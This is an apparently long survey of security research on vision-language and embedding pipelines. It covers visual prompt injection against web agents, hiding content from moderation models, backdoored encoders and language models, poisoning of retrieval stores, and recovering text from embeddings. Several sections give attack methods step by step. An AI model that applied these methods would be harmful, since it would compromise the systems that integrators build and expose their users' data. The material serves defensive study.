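In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image has to shrink before a model reports the text hidden in it. They generated 300 images with text hidden in textures such as foliage. An image counted as a success if a model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did after shrinking. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. They had selected images that worked at 64 × 64, which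 probably explains part of the drop at larger sizes. They describe 64 × 64 as a stress test.

A model can also report an instruction without following it. In a web-browsing test, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant action in only 4.00%. The action rate for images from a simpler generator was 2.33%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested defences, on a smaller open model. Blurring, compression and other simple transformations left the attack's success rate at 67% to 69%, compared with 68% with no defence. A detector that compared the full-size image with nine shrunken versions cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker adapted once. It rejected none of the 110 clean images, but it needs ten views of every input.

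Two programs can process different versions of an image even if neither shrinks it. Some photo files contain a standard picture plus a "gain map", extra data that a high-dynamic-range screen uses to brighten parts of it. Software that ignores the gain map processes only the standard picture. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, built files in which the standard picture and the high-dynamic-range version were unrelated. They took 100 sexual images that six commercial moderation services had all flagged, and hid each behind a harmless standard picture. All six services and nine vision-language models then passed all 100 files.

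The failure occurred because the moderator and the viewer decoded the file differently, even though each model interpreted the pixels it received correctly. This is a particular risk when one vendor checks an image and another company displays it. The reverse attack, in which a user saw a harmless picture while an AI agent received altered task information, succeeded in at least 95% of cases for each of five agents. The gain map has to remain in the file until someone views it, so an integrator that converts uploads to plain images before checking and displaying them should remove the discrepancy.

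### Inputs that make the pipeline expensive

An attacker may want to slow the system down rather than make it give wrong answers. In many pipelines, the first model's output determines which later models run. A traffic camera's object detector, for example, might send images of people to a face recogniser and images of cars to a number-plate reader that needs about 32 times as much computation per item. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the route that needs the most computation and perturbs the image so that the detector reports many objects of the kind sent along that route.

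An attack with full access to the models increased the computation in one pipeline 2,407-fold. With the same limit on the perturbation, the best attack on the detector alone increased it 117-fold. Another detector attack reduced the computation in a smart-home pipeline to 0.73 times the normal amount, because the extra work never reached the models that need the most computation. An attacker who knew the pipeline's layout but had only stand-in detectors still increased the computation 3.6- to 58-fold.

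The five main test pipelines used untrained models, so those multiples may not apply to real products. But Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models, and its throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Limiting the queues between models restored the speed only by discarding 96.7% of detections. If the later models belong to vendors that charge per call, the integrator would pay for the extra work.

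### When robustness composes

Testing can show that known attacks fail, but sometimes it is possible to prove that no small perturbation can work. Suppose that an input change of size d moves the embedding by at most L × d, whatever the input:

‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

L is called a Lipschitz constant of the encoder. Let m now stand for the margin rather than the matching step. The margin is the distance from e(x) to the decision boundary, beyond which the system would decide differently. If ‖δ‖ < m/L, then

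‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ < L × (m/L) = m

so the embedding cannot reach the boundary, and the decision stays the same. With L = 5 and m = 0.2, the safe radius is 0.2/5 = 0.04. Larger changes may or may not flip the decision.

In a face login that uses cosine similarity and embeddings of length 1, the score cannot change by more than the distance the embedding moves. The margin is therefore at least the gap between the score and the threshold. A stranger who scores 0 against a threshold of 0.9 has a margin of at least 0.9. If L = 5, the safe radius is at least 0.9/5 = 0.18.

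These radii are small. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 of the brightness range produces a perturbation of size 1.5. The attack described above on an unprotected classifier needed a perturbation of size 3.7 on average. For the guarantee to cover realistic attacks, an encoder would need a much smaller L, or the system would need much larger margins.

For a chain of steps, the constants multiply:

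L = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

Shrinking an image by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. If an encoder with L = 5 follows, the product of the two constants is 1.25, so a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.2/1.25 = 0.16 in the original image.

The calculation fails when the chain includes a face detector, because a tiny change to the image can make the detector's box jump to different pixels. The chain as a whole may then have no finite L. Croft and colleagues observed such shifts even when attacker and target used the same detector. The shifts happened to weaken the attacks, but they still make a proof that covers only the encoder insufficient. The integrator would need to hold the crop fixed or show separately that it does not move. Text poses a different problem because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change in wording.

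One version of the claim that an attacker must beat every stage can be proved. If the system admits someone only when all stages accept, a single stage that keeps rejecting will keep an intruder out. Suppose the liveness check is certain to reject an intruder's image under any change smaller than 0.04, and the matcher under any change smaller than 0.18. The system is then certain to reject the image under any change smaller than 0.18, the larger of the two radii. But a genuine user is guaranteed not to be locked out only up to the smaller of the radii for their own photo, since either stage can reject them.

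In a multi-vendor pipeline, no single company has all the values needed to calculate the guarantee. The encoder vendor has the model's weights and can estimate L, but it does not know the integrator's threshold. An integrator that receives embeddings can measure m, but it can only test the encoder from outside. The largest movement it finds is a lower bound on L, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. For instance, a hidden trigger planted in the encoder could cause a huge movement that ordinary tests would miss. The vendor would therefore have to publish a proven upper bound on L, and the integrator would have to redo the calculation whenever the encoder changed.

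## Backdoored encoders and poisoned vector stores

Adversarial examples work against models that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can tamper with the pipeline can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally and passes ordinary tests. Another option is to leave the models unchanged and poison a stored collection by adding entries that the matching step will wrongly return.

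Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use "poisoning" in an older sense, to mean malicious records in a model's training data, and count backdoors as one variety. A vector store needs no training, so a poisoned entry can take effect as soon as someone adds it.

To express a backdoor as a formula, let e be an honest encoder, e′ a backdoored copy, and x* the input x with the trigger added. Let r be a reference input, such as a photo of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The attacker wants

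e′(x) ≈ e(x) for ordinary inputs, and e′(x*) ≈ e′(r)

To get a backdoored encoder into the pipeline, an attacker must be its vendor, break into the vendor's systems, or persuade the integrator to adopt a tampered copy.

### Why later steps inherit a backdoor

Suppose an integrator downloads e′ and trains its own classifier m on clean data. The backdoor still works, because m receives only embeddings. If e′(x*) and e′(r) are identical, then

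m(e′(x*)) = m(e′(r))

for every possible m. Careful training cannot separate two inputs that reach the classifier as the same list of numbers. In practice the two embeddings are merely close. The decision is still the same if the distance between them is smaller than the distance from e′(r) to the decision boundary.

A matching step that involves no training inherits the backdoor in the same way. In the earlier face login example, the stranger's photo had a similarity of 0 to the user's template. Suppose a backdoored encoder returns the embedding of the user's own new photo whenever the stranger wears a certain pair of sunglasses. The similarity is then 0.9856, and the matching step lets the stranger in even though it is working correctly.

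For the attack to work, the later step has to classify r as the attacker expects, since the trigger only makes x* resemble r. The encoder also has to keep the backdoor. Partial tuning leaves the encoder unchanged because the integrator trains only m. Under full tuning, the integrator also retrains the encoder on its own data, which might erase the backdoor.

### Attacks on reused components, 2017 to 2021

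Zhang, Ji and Wang studied the problem in *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (2017), when developers were already widely reusing each other's models. Of 27,123 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 3,738 (13.8%) used at least one of seven popular components.

One of their targets was a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from medical records. Its encoder held a vector for each of 2,761 medical events and computed a patient's embedding as a weighted average of the vectors for that patient's events. The attacker picked one patient and changed 20 of the vectors to move that patient's embedding towards the wrong diagnosis. The changes were limited in size so that other patients' embeddings barely moved.

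The attacker had 1,000 of the developer's training records but did not know which classifier the developer would use. The attack produced the wrong diagnosis in 73% to 94% of trials, depending on the disease and the classifier. It changed the predictions for at most about 1.3% of other patients. With only 100 records, the success rate was 55% to 91%.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, removed the need for the developer's data. Their attacker has only the image to be misclassified and one reference image from the desired class. The method has three steps:

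1. Make noisy copies of both images, and find the entries of the embedding that stay large and stable across the copies.
2. Find the encoder weights that strongly affect those entries for the target image but barely affect the reference image.
3. Adjust those weights slightly, and repeat until the target's embedding stops changing.

In a skin-cancer system, 98% of the chosen images received the diagnosis the attacker wanted, while accuracy on other skin images changed by 0.3 percentage points. Full tuning did not remove the effect, and the attack's success rate settled at around 96% after 400 or more passes through the developer's data. The choice of classifier mattered more, with success rates ranging from 80% to 99% across three alternative designs. Of the tampered encoders, 73% worked with every design.

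Both attacks require the attacker to choose the inputs in advance. This restricts an attacker less when the target is a face login, because an intruder knows whose face will be in front of the camera. Ji and colleagues report a 97% success rate at making a face recognition system identify a given photo as a chosen person.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, created a trigger that works on almost any image. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and a set of unlabelled images, and trains e′ to make three similarities as high as possible:

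- **Attack:** between e′(x*) and e′(r), so that images with the trigger resemble the reference.
- **Anchor:** between e′(r) and e(r), so that later classifiers still recognise the reference.
- **Disguise:** between e′(x) and e(x), so that ordinary images keep their embeddings.

In the main test, the trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. Jia and colleagues used the backdoored encoder to train a classifier on clean, labelled images. The classifier labelled 99.73% of images with the square as trucks, the attacker's chosen class, compared with 10.38% when the encoder was clean. Accuracy on ordinary images was 76.18% with the backdoored encoder and 76.14% with the clean one, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

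All three terms were necessary. The attack's success rate fell to 59% without the anchor. Removing the disguise cut it to 9% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 50%, because the classifier no longer classified the reference correctly. Success also depended on the choice of reference. One photo of a truck gave 99.73%, but two others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier misclassified them. Using all three photos restored success to 99.24%, so an attacker who doesn't know the classifier can compensate by collecting more references.

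Jia and colleagues also put backdoors in a Google image encoder and in OpenAI's CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in that setting, even though the attacker had changed only the image encoder. An intact component therefore gives little protection when its output is compared with that of a backdoored one.

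Defences did poorly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a classifier, flags classifiers that score above 2, so it missed all three backdoored ones, which scored 1.25 to 1.94. A detector trained on clean and backdoored encoders was right 52% of the time, close to guessing, though the test included only six encoders. A defence against image patches reduced attack success to between 46% and 60% but could not guarantee any correct answers.

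Triggers can be more natural than a white square covering a tenth of the picture, which would look odd at a building entrance. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, developed a way to detect triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. In a compromised network, their method's top five guesses included the true trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *FIDA* (2026) uses natural facial features as triggers in a face encoder and reports high success against several defences. Its tests were entirely digital, so it is unclear how well make-up or accessories would work in front of a real camera.

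### Backdoors in document search, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have studied backdoors in image models and text classifiers for years, but in October 2025 *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* still described work on embedding models as early-stage. The newer studies mostly concern text retrieval.

Earlier attacks on retrieval, such as TrojanRAG in 2024, trained an encoder to favour malicious passages, but someone also had to insert those passages into the vector store. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs no inserted passages. The attacker supplies a tampered encoder, which the integrator uses to index its own genuine documents. The system's language model is an agent that reads the results, decides whether to search again and writes the next query.

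Xu and colleagues backdoored two public text encoders, using "author", "how" or "##" as the trigger, and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer (the F1 score). On questions without the trigger, the backdoor changed the score by less than two points. Adding the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points, because the encoder ranked irrelevant passages above useful ones.

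A second version pushed one existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, into the results. When a question contained the trigger, the article appeared in the top three in every search round for at least 99.8% of questions, even though the agent kept changing its query. A third version made the agent search longer. At its strongest setting, it increased the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%, while the answers got worse.

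The attacker does not need to type the trigger word, "author", because ordinary questions can already contain it. On 90 such questions, scores fell by 14 to 35 points. However, an integrator might notice this drop by testing "author" questions separately and comparing encoders, since the reassuring test results came from questions without the trigger.

Retraining on clean data did not help. One encoder's score on triggered questions was 25.6 before retraining and 25.5 after five passes. Xu and colleagues also report that an attacker can weaken the signals that several backdoor detectors rely on.

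A backdoor consists only of altered weights, unlike malicious code in a model file or in a gateway's software. *DisarmRAG* (2025), which describes another attack that relies on integrators adopting a tampered public retriever, points out that "safetensors", a file format designed to prevent hidden code from running, does not protect against altered weights. A digital signature doesn't either if the publisher inserted the backdoor before signing.

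An integrator could compare a suspect encoder's embeddings with those of a trusted copy. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring how far backdoors shift the embeddings of inputs without a trigger. But BadEncoder's disguise term is designed to keep that shift small, and DisarmRAG restricts its edits for the same reason. The integrator may also have no trusted copy of a hosted encoder.

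The model that writes the answer can carry a backdoor too. In *RAGLeak* (2026), a tampered language model answers normally until a question contains the trigger, then returns the retrieved passages in encoded form. The attack does not alter the encoder or the store. An outsider who can ask questions could use it to read documents the integrator meant to keep private.

### Poisoning the answer to a chosen question

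An attacker who cannot tamper with a model may still be able to add a document. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG as an example of planting passages that rank highly and steer the answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give two conditions that a planted passage p has to meet for a chosen question q:

- **Retrieval:** e(p) is close enough to e(q) for p to be among the k passages returned.
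- **Generation:** the language model, given q and the retrieved passages, produces the attacker's answer.

For example, an attacker might want a shop's help page to give the refund period as 90 days when it is 30. The planted passage has to be about refund periods, or the search will not return it, and it has to make the model answer 90 despite any genuine passages that give the figure as 30.

An attacker needs little access for this kind of poisoning, since the integrator embeds the planted text. Mu and colleagues note that a small amount of malicious text can be enough. But the attacker has to anticipate the question, because a passage about refunds is unlikely to affect the answer to a question about delivery times.

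### The Black-Hole Attack

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to poison the results of most queries without knowing any of them. The attacker places vectors near the centre of the collection. These become neighbours of many queries because of hubness, the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

For example, the two templates from the face login, (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), are at right angles, and their average is (0.64, 0.30, 0.02). Scaled to length 1, that average has a similarity of 0.71 to both. A search for the nearest neighbour of either template would return the average before the other template.

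Something similar holds for larger collections. Let c be the average of all the stored vectors, each of length 1, and let h be c scaled to length 1. The average similarity between a vector x and the collection is

x · c = ‖c‖ (x · h)

If x · h is positive, h is more similar to x than the stored vectors are on average, because ‖c‖ is less than 1. But to be the nearest neighbour, h has to be more similar to x than every stored vector is, and whether it is depends on the number of dimensions.

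Suppose each point has 1,000 entries that vary independently with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a point to the centre is then about 1,000, and the squared distance between two points is about 2,000 because both points vary. Differences in individual entries largely cancel out, so the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of only about 90. For a stored point to be closer to another point than the centre is, their squared distance would have to be about 11 standard deviations below average. With 10 entries, the average squared distances are 10 and 20, and about one pair of points in nine has a squared distance below 10, so this kind of hubness needs many dimensions.

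The centre is normally empty because a point near it would need nearly all of its 1,000 entries to be close to average at once. Almost every point has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the centre. Li and colleagues found such a gap in the middle of real text embeddings, both in the whole collection and within groups of similar documents. Anything an attacker puts in this gap has no nearby points to compete with.

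They also proved a condition under which the centre is closer to a given vector than any other stored vector is. The proof assumes normally distributed vectors. For d independent entries with a variance of 1, a slightly stricter form of the condition is

2(d − 2√(d t₂)) > d + 2√(d t₁) + 2t₁

with t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ), where n is the number of vectors and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the left side is about 1,481 and the right side about 1,156, so the condition holds. A larger collection raises t₂ and makes the condition harder to meet, because some genuine neighbour is more likely to be very close. In real embeddings the entries are correlated, which has the same effect as having fewer dimensions.

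Real collections also cover many topics, and the overall centre may not be close to any of them. Li and colleagues therefore divided the vectors into clusters of similar items and placed poisoned vectors at the centre of each. A smaller cluster has fewer genuine vectors that could be nearer than the poisoned one. With clusters of about 100 vectors, the centre was the nearest neighbour at least 74% of the time by cosine distance, and this rate did not fall as the collection grew to 100,000 vectors.

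Malicious entries made up about 1% of the vectors. They filled roughly 30% of top-ten results when they were all placed at one centre, and roughly 80% when they were placed at cluster centres. The 80% figure is a best case for the attacker. In the detailed results for three public question-and-document datasets, the share was 65% to 81% for HotpotQA, 46% to 59% for Natural Questions and 30% to 58% for MS MARCO, depending on the encoder and the search method.

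For a store of 100,000 vectors, 1% means 1,000 extra entries, far more than a few planted documents, and a bulk upload of that size might attract attention. With 0.1%, or 100 entries, the share for one encoder fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA, from 53% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO.

Poisoning the store also worsened the final answers of a complete question-answering system, lowering the F1 score from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another set of questions.

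A face login should be less exposed, because the nearest neighbour must also score above a threshold. In the two-template example, the average scored 0.71, well below the threshold of 0.9. A threshold would do little to protect a document search, because the poisoned entries score higher than the genuine ones.

### Four levels of access

The attacker always needs a way to add vectors to the store, such as the store's key, a dishonest employee at the store's operator, or a dataset that the integrator loads. This is separate from being able to read the store. Li and colleagues compare four levels of access, which differ mainly in what the attacker uses to find the centres. The table gives the share of top-ten results that were malicious.

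| What the attacker can use | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector in the store | 77% | 53% | 55% |
| A tenth of the vectors | 62% | 26% | 19% |
| Public questions and the same encoder | 93% | 81% | 39% |
| A public dataset of ready-made embeddings, which the victim later downloads | Not tested; 71% to 76% on three other datasets | | |

An attacker with only public questions did better on two of the three datasets than one who had copied the whole store. Questions tend to resemble one another in form, so they occupy a somewhat different region of the embedding space from the documents. An attacker who clusters questions from other datasets can put the poison where new questions are likely to fall. This worked on 10 of 14 datasets. On the other four, questions and documents overlapped almost completely, and the attack had little effect.

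Only the public-dataset version of the attack requires no access to the victim's vector store. The attacker uploads a poisoned copy of a dataset, and the integrator imports the malicious vectors into the store.

In all four versions, the attacker chooses the vectors first and then attaches text to them. An attacker who can only add a page to the company's wiki cannot do this, because the integrator's encoder determines the page's vector. PoisonedRAG therefore suits an attacker who can write documents and knows the question, while the Black-Hole Attack suits one who can write vectors but does not know the question.

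The integrator can therefore also check the store by embedding its text again with a trusted encoder and comparing the results with the stored vectors, which should expose vectors that do not match their text. Li and colleagues say that embedding everything again with a new model removes the poison, but they consider it too expensive to do often in production. That may be true for billions of vectors, but embedding 100,000 one-page passages would cost $1.60 at the price quoted earlier for OpenAI's smaller model.

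### Filters, hubness reduction and their cost

One defence reduces hubness by changing the embeddings. Li and colleagues tested three such methods: Z-score normalisation and CL2, which rescale the vectors, and noHub, which moves them to new positions on a sphere. They also built a filter that uses a small sample of stored vectors as test queries, counts how often each entry is retrieved, and removes entries with more than twice the median count among those retrieved at least once.

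The table shows the share of top-ten results that were malicious when the attacker had copied the whole store. Recall is the share of correct results that the search still found.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 53% | 55% | |
| Z-score normalisation | 83% | 69% | 65% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1% | 47% | 14% | 5–11% |
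| Counting filter | 7% | 2% | 2% | 95–96% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack worse on all three datasets. CL2 stopped most of it but lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the correct results, which few integrators would accept in daily use. noHub made the search almost useless.

The counting filter looks much better and takes seconds with a fast search index, but it did far less against an attacker who had clustered public questions. The malicious share fell only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions. The filter's test queries come from the documents, so they rarely reach the region where that attacker put the poison. Past questions from real users might make better test queries.

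An existing filter, SeCon-RAG, had the same weakness. It removes vectors that lie too close to a cluster's centre. It caught 98.3% of the poison from an attacker who had copied the store, but only 13.5% from one who had used public questions. TrustRAG, which splits each set of ten results into two groups and discards the denser one, caught 73.7% and 58.3% respectively. Even at 73.7%, if an average of 7.7 of the ten results are malicious, about two of them remain, alongside at most 2.3 genuine ones.

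## Recovering text and faces from embeddings

Integrators often assume that an embedding is safe to hand to another company, because nobody can read a refund policy or recognise a face in a list of numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that an encoder keeps the meaning of a text and discards the wording. In the document search, the embedding vendor receives the passages as plain text anyway, so the assumption matters mainly for the vector-store company and anyone who breaks into it.

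A program may be able to recover text from a vector that a person cannot read. A fixed-length vector must lose information from a long document, but it has plenty of room for a whole sentence. GTR-base, an open text encoder used in many of these experiments, returns 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits each. Specifying 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 32 × 15 = 480 bits. Having enough capacity does not prove that the encoder preserves the sentence.

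Embedding inversion reconstructs an input from its embedding, and it can succeed to different degrees. Exact recovery gets every word right, a close paraphrase gives the meaning in other words, and attribute inference yields a single fact, such as the topic of an email, without any of its text. For a face, the attacker may only need an image that the matching step accepts, whether or not it looks like the person. Getting more words right does not always reveal more sensitive information. A reconstruction with 30 of 32 words right may still have the wrong account number, and a paraphrase may reveal a secret without repeating a word of the original.

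### Guess, compare and correct

The best-known text attack is vec2text, from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker holds an embedding v and can send texts to the encoder e that produced it. The aim is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to v:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(e(x), v)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the attack improves one guess in rounds:

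1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings turns v into a first guess, x₀.
2. The attacker sends x₀ to the encoder and gets back e(x₀).
3. The attacker subtracts this from the target. The difference, v − e(x₀), shows how the guess is off.
4. A second trained model takes v, e(x₀), the difference and the words of x₀, and writes a corrected guess, x₁.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new guess.

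In one example, the hidden text described a German glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and date, Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year but the wrong day and town, with a similarity of 0.99. The third was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth was exact.

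The table shows results for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rounds of correction | Recovered exactly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31.9 |
| 1 | 0% | 50.7 |
| 20 | 40.2% | 83.9 |
| 50 | 40.6% | 85.4 |
| 50, keeping several candidates each round | 92.0% | 97.3 |

The attack succeeds mostly because it re-embeds its guesses with the encoder to test them. In a separate comparison, it recovered 52.0% of passages exactly after 50 rounds with re-embedding and 4.2% without it. The first guess hardly mattered, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when starting from the trained model's guess.

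With an older OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages of about 81, though the longer reconstructions still had most of the right words. Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer than 128 tokens, while a document search may well embed a page at a time, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of how often whole pages could be recovered exactly.

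Recovering only part of a text can still do harm. On hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, the attack reproduced 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of patients' full names. The names were invented to replace ones removed from the records, and every test note contained at least one.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the main test with the published models and recovered 94% of passages exactly. They also found that the attack models worked best on passages of the length they were trained on. A model trained on 128-token passages recovered only 4.8% of 32-token ones. On several kinds of text outside the training data, their scores were well below the original results.

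They then tried passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. The attack recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from the older OpenAI encoder's embeddings, so an encoder can evidently preserve spelling as well as meaning. The attack recovered none from GTR-base.

### Current commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two encoders sold through APIs, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and trained a new attack on GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 inputs of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

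| Type of input | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the failed reconstructions were still close to the original text. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in context, every prose category scored above 87 out of 100 for every encoder, while code scored between 47 and 68. But BERTScore does not measure whether a name or a number was recovered correctly, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test that separately.

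The health-related inputs were instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. No test measured how much the attack model could guess without a real embedding, so part of the 47.4% could reflect predictable wording.

The ranking of the encoders is less certain than the basic finding. Each result comes from a single training run, and a different attack might rank the encoders differently. Elaasar and Lopes gave no confidence intervals, but with 800 inputs, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way for the 47.4% figure.

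These rates are also not comparable with the 92% from 2023, because the newer test used at most five rounds and kept one candidate, while the older one used 50 rounds and kept several. Keeping several candidates more than doubled exact recovery in the 2023 experiments, so an attacker who used more rounds and candidates would probably exceed the rates in the table. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many companies and criminals could afford.

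### Attackers with less access

Vec2text needs many text–embedding pairs for training, but anyone who can query the encoder can make them. Later attacks need fewer pairs, or none. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares several of these attacks.

ALGEN (2025) avoids training a new text generator for each victim. The attacker trains one generator on embeddings from their own encoder, a. A small set of examples then serves to fit a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's:

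W = argmin over W of Σ ‖W e(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ)‖²

The attacker multiplies a stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the generator. Accounts of what ALGEN requires differ. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) lists a few leaked text–embedding pairs, while Raelijohn and colleagues list leaked embeddings without their texts, plus queries to the victim's encoder. The difference may matter little in practice, because an attacker with query access can make such pairs by embedding their own sentences.

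Zero2Text (2026) requires no leaked text-embedding pairs and no training in advance. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker sends some of them to the victim's encoder. The attacker uses each returned embedding to improve a linear map from their own embedding space to the victim's, then uses the map to score and select the proposed sentences. ZSinvert, a related attack, has a language model write a rough candidate and then paraphrase it repeatedly, keeping versions whose embeddings are closer to the target embedding.

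TEIA (2024) works without queries. The attacker trains a substitute encoder on a small leaked set of texts paired with their embeddings. TEIA's reconstructions were much weaker. On one set of questions embedded with an OpenAI encoder, it scored 0.22 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. An older attack scored 0.14.

| Attack | Queries to the victim's encoder | Other material |
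|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | Many text–embedding pairs, which queries can supply |
| ALGEN | Yes, in Raelijohn and colleagues' account | A small leaked set |
| Zero2Text, ZSinvert | Yes | None beyond the stolen embedding |
| TEIA | No | A small leaked set of pairs |
| vec2vec | No, and the encoder can be unknown | Many embeddings without their texts |

### Translating from an unknown encoder

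Keeping the encoder secret seems to block all but the last attack in the table. Two encoders give the same sentence unrelated coordinates, so an attack model built for one cannot use the other's output. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one encoder's embeddings into another's without needing any text embedded by both.

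The idea is that good encoders agree on which texts are similar, even though their coordinates differ. Matching two embedding spaces is then a little like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country by the distances between towns. If e₁ is the unknown encoder and e₂ is one the attacker can use, the attacker wants a function F such that

F(e₁(x)) ≈ e₂(x)

Vec2vec converts embeddings from both encoders into a shared space and back out again. Training pushes the translator towards four properties:

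- A second network, trained to spot translated embeddings, cannot tell them from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space returns nearly unchanged.
- An embedding translated to the other encoder's space and back also returns nearly unchanged.
- Embeddings that were similar before translation are similar afterwards.

In one test, removing either the round trip between encoders or the preservation of similarities reduced correct matches from 91% to about zero.

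Jha and colleagues trained translators on question-and-answer text from Wikipedia, using a million passages for each encoder, with no passage shared between encoders. For every pairing of five text encoders, they measured how often a translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to 8,191 others. The rate was 82% to 100%, depending on the pair. On medical records, it was 46% to 100% for pairs built on the same type of language model and 1% to 60% for other pairs.

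An attacker can infer attributes from a translated embedding by comparing it with the embeddings of known terms. For example, the attacker embeds a list of disease names with e₂ and finds the ones closest to the translated record. With a list of 2,673 descriptions, at least one of the ten closest was correct for 9% to 36% of records when the encoders were of different types, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. When the encoders were of the same type, the raw embeddings gave better results than the translated ones.

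The recovered text matched the original emails only roughly. For example, an off-the-shelf inversion method turned the embedding of an email announcing an expense report ready for approval into a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. The output revealed some information for up to 80% of emails, as graded by a language model, depending on the pair of encoders. The test used only 50 emails, and revealing "some information" is a much weaker standard than exact recovery.

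The attack also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, one translator found the right match 1% of the time; with 50,000 it reached 81%, and with a million, 92%. A small company might not store enough embeddings. The translators tested on medical records and emails were also trained on the unknown encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia text. A thief with only a hospital's store would have to train a translator on the hospital's own embeddings, which is harder to arrange and less well tested.

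### Pages rebuilt from a visual index

Some newer document search systems embed an image of each page and store one vector for each small square of it, instead of a single vector for a passage, so the index holds far more information. The main encoder that Liu and colleagues attacked produced an average of 1,241 vectors per page, each with 320 entries, which were stored in reading order.

The attack needs only the index, public encoders and public pages for training. It first identifies which encoder produced the vectors and works out the shape of the page. An image generator trained on about 683,000 public pages then starts from random noise and refines it into a page in 50 steps, guided by the stored vectors.

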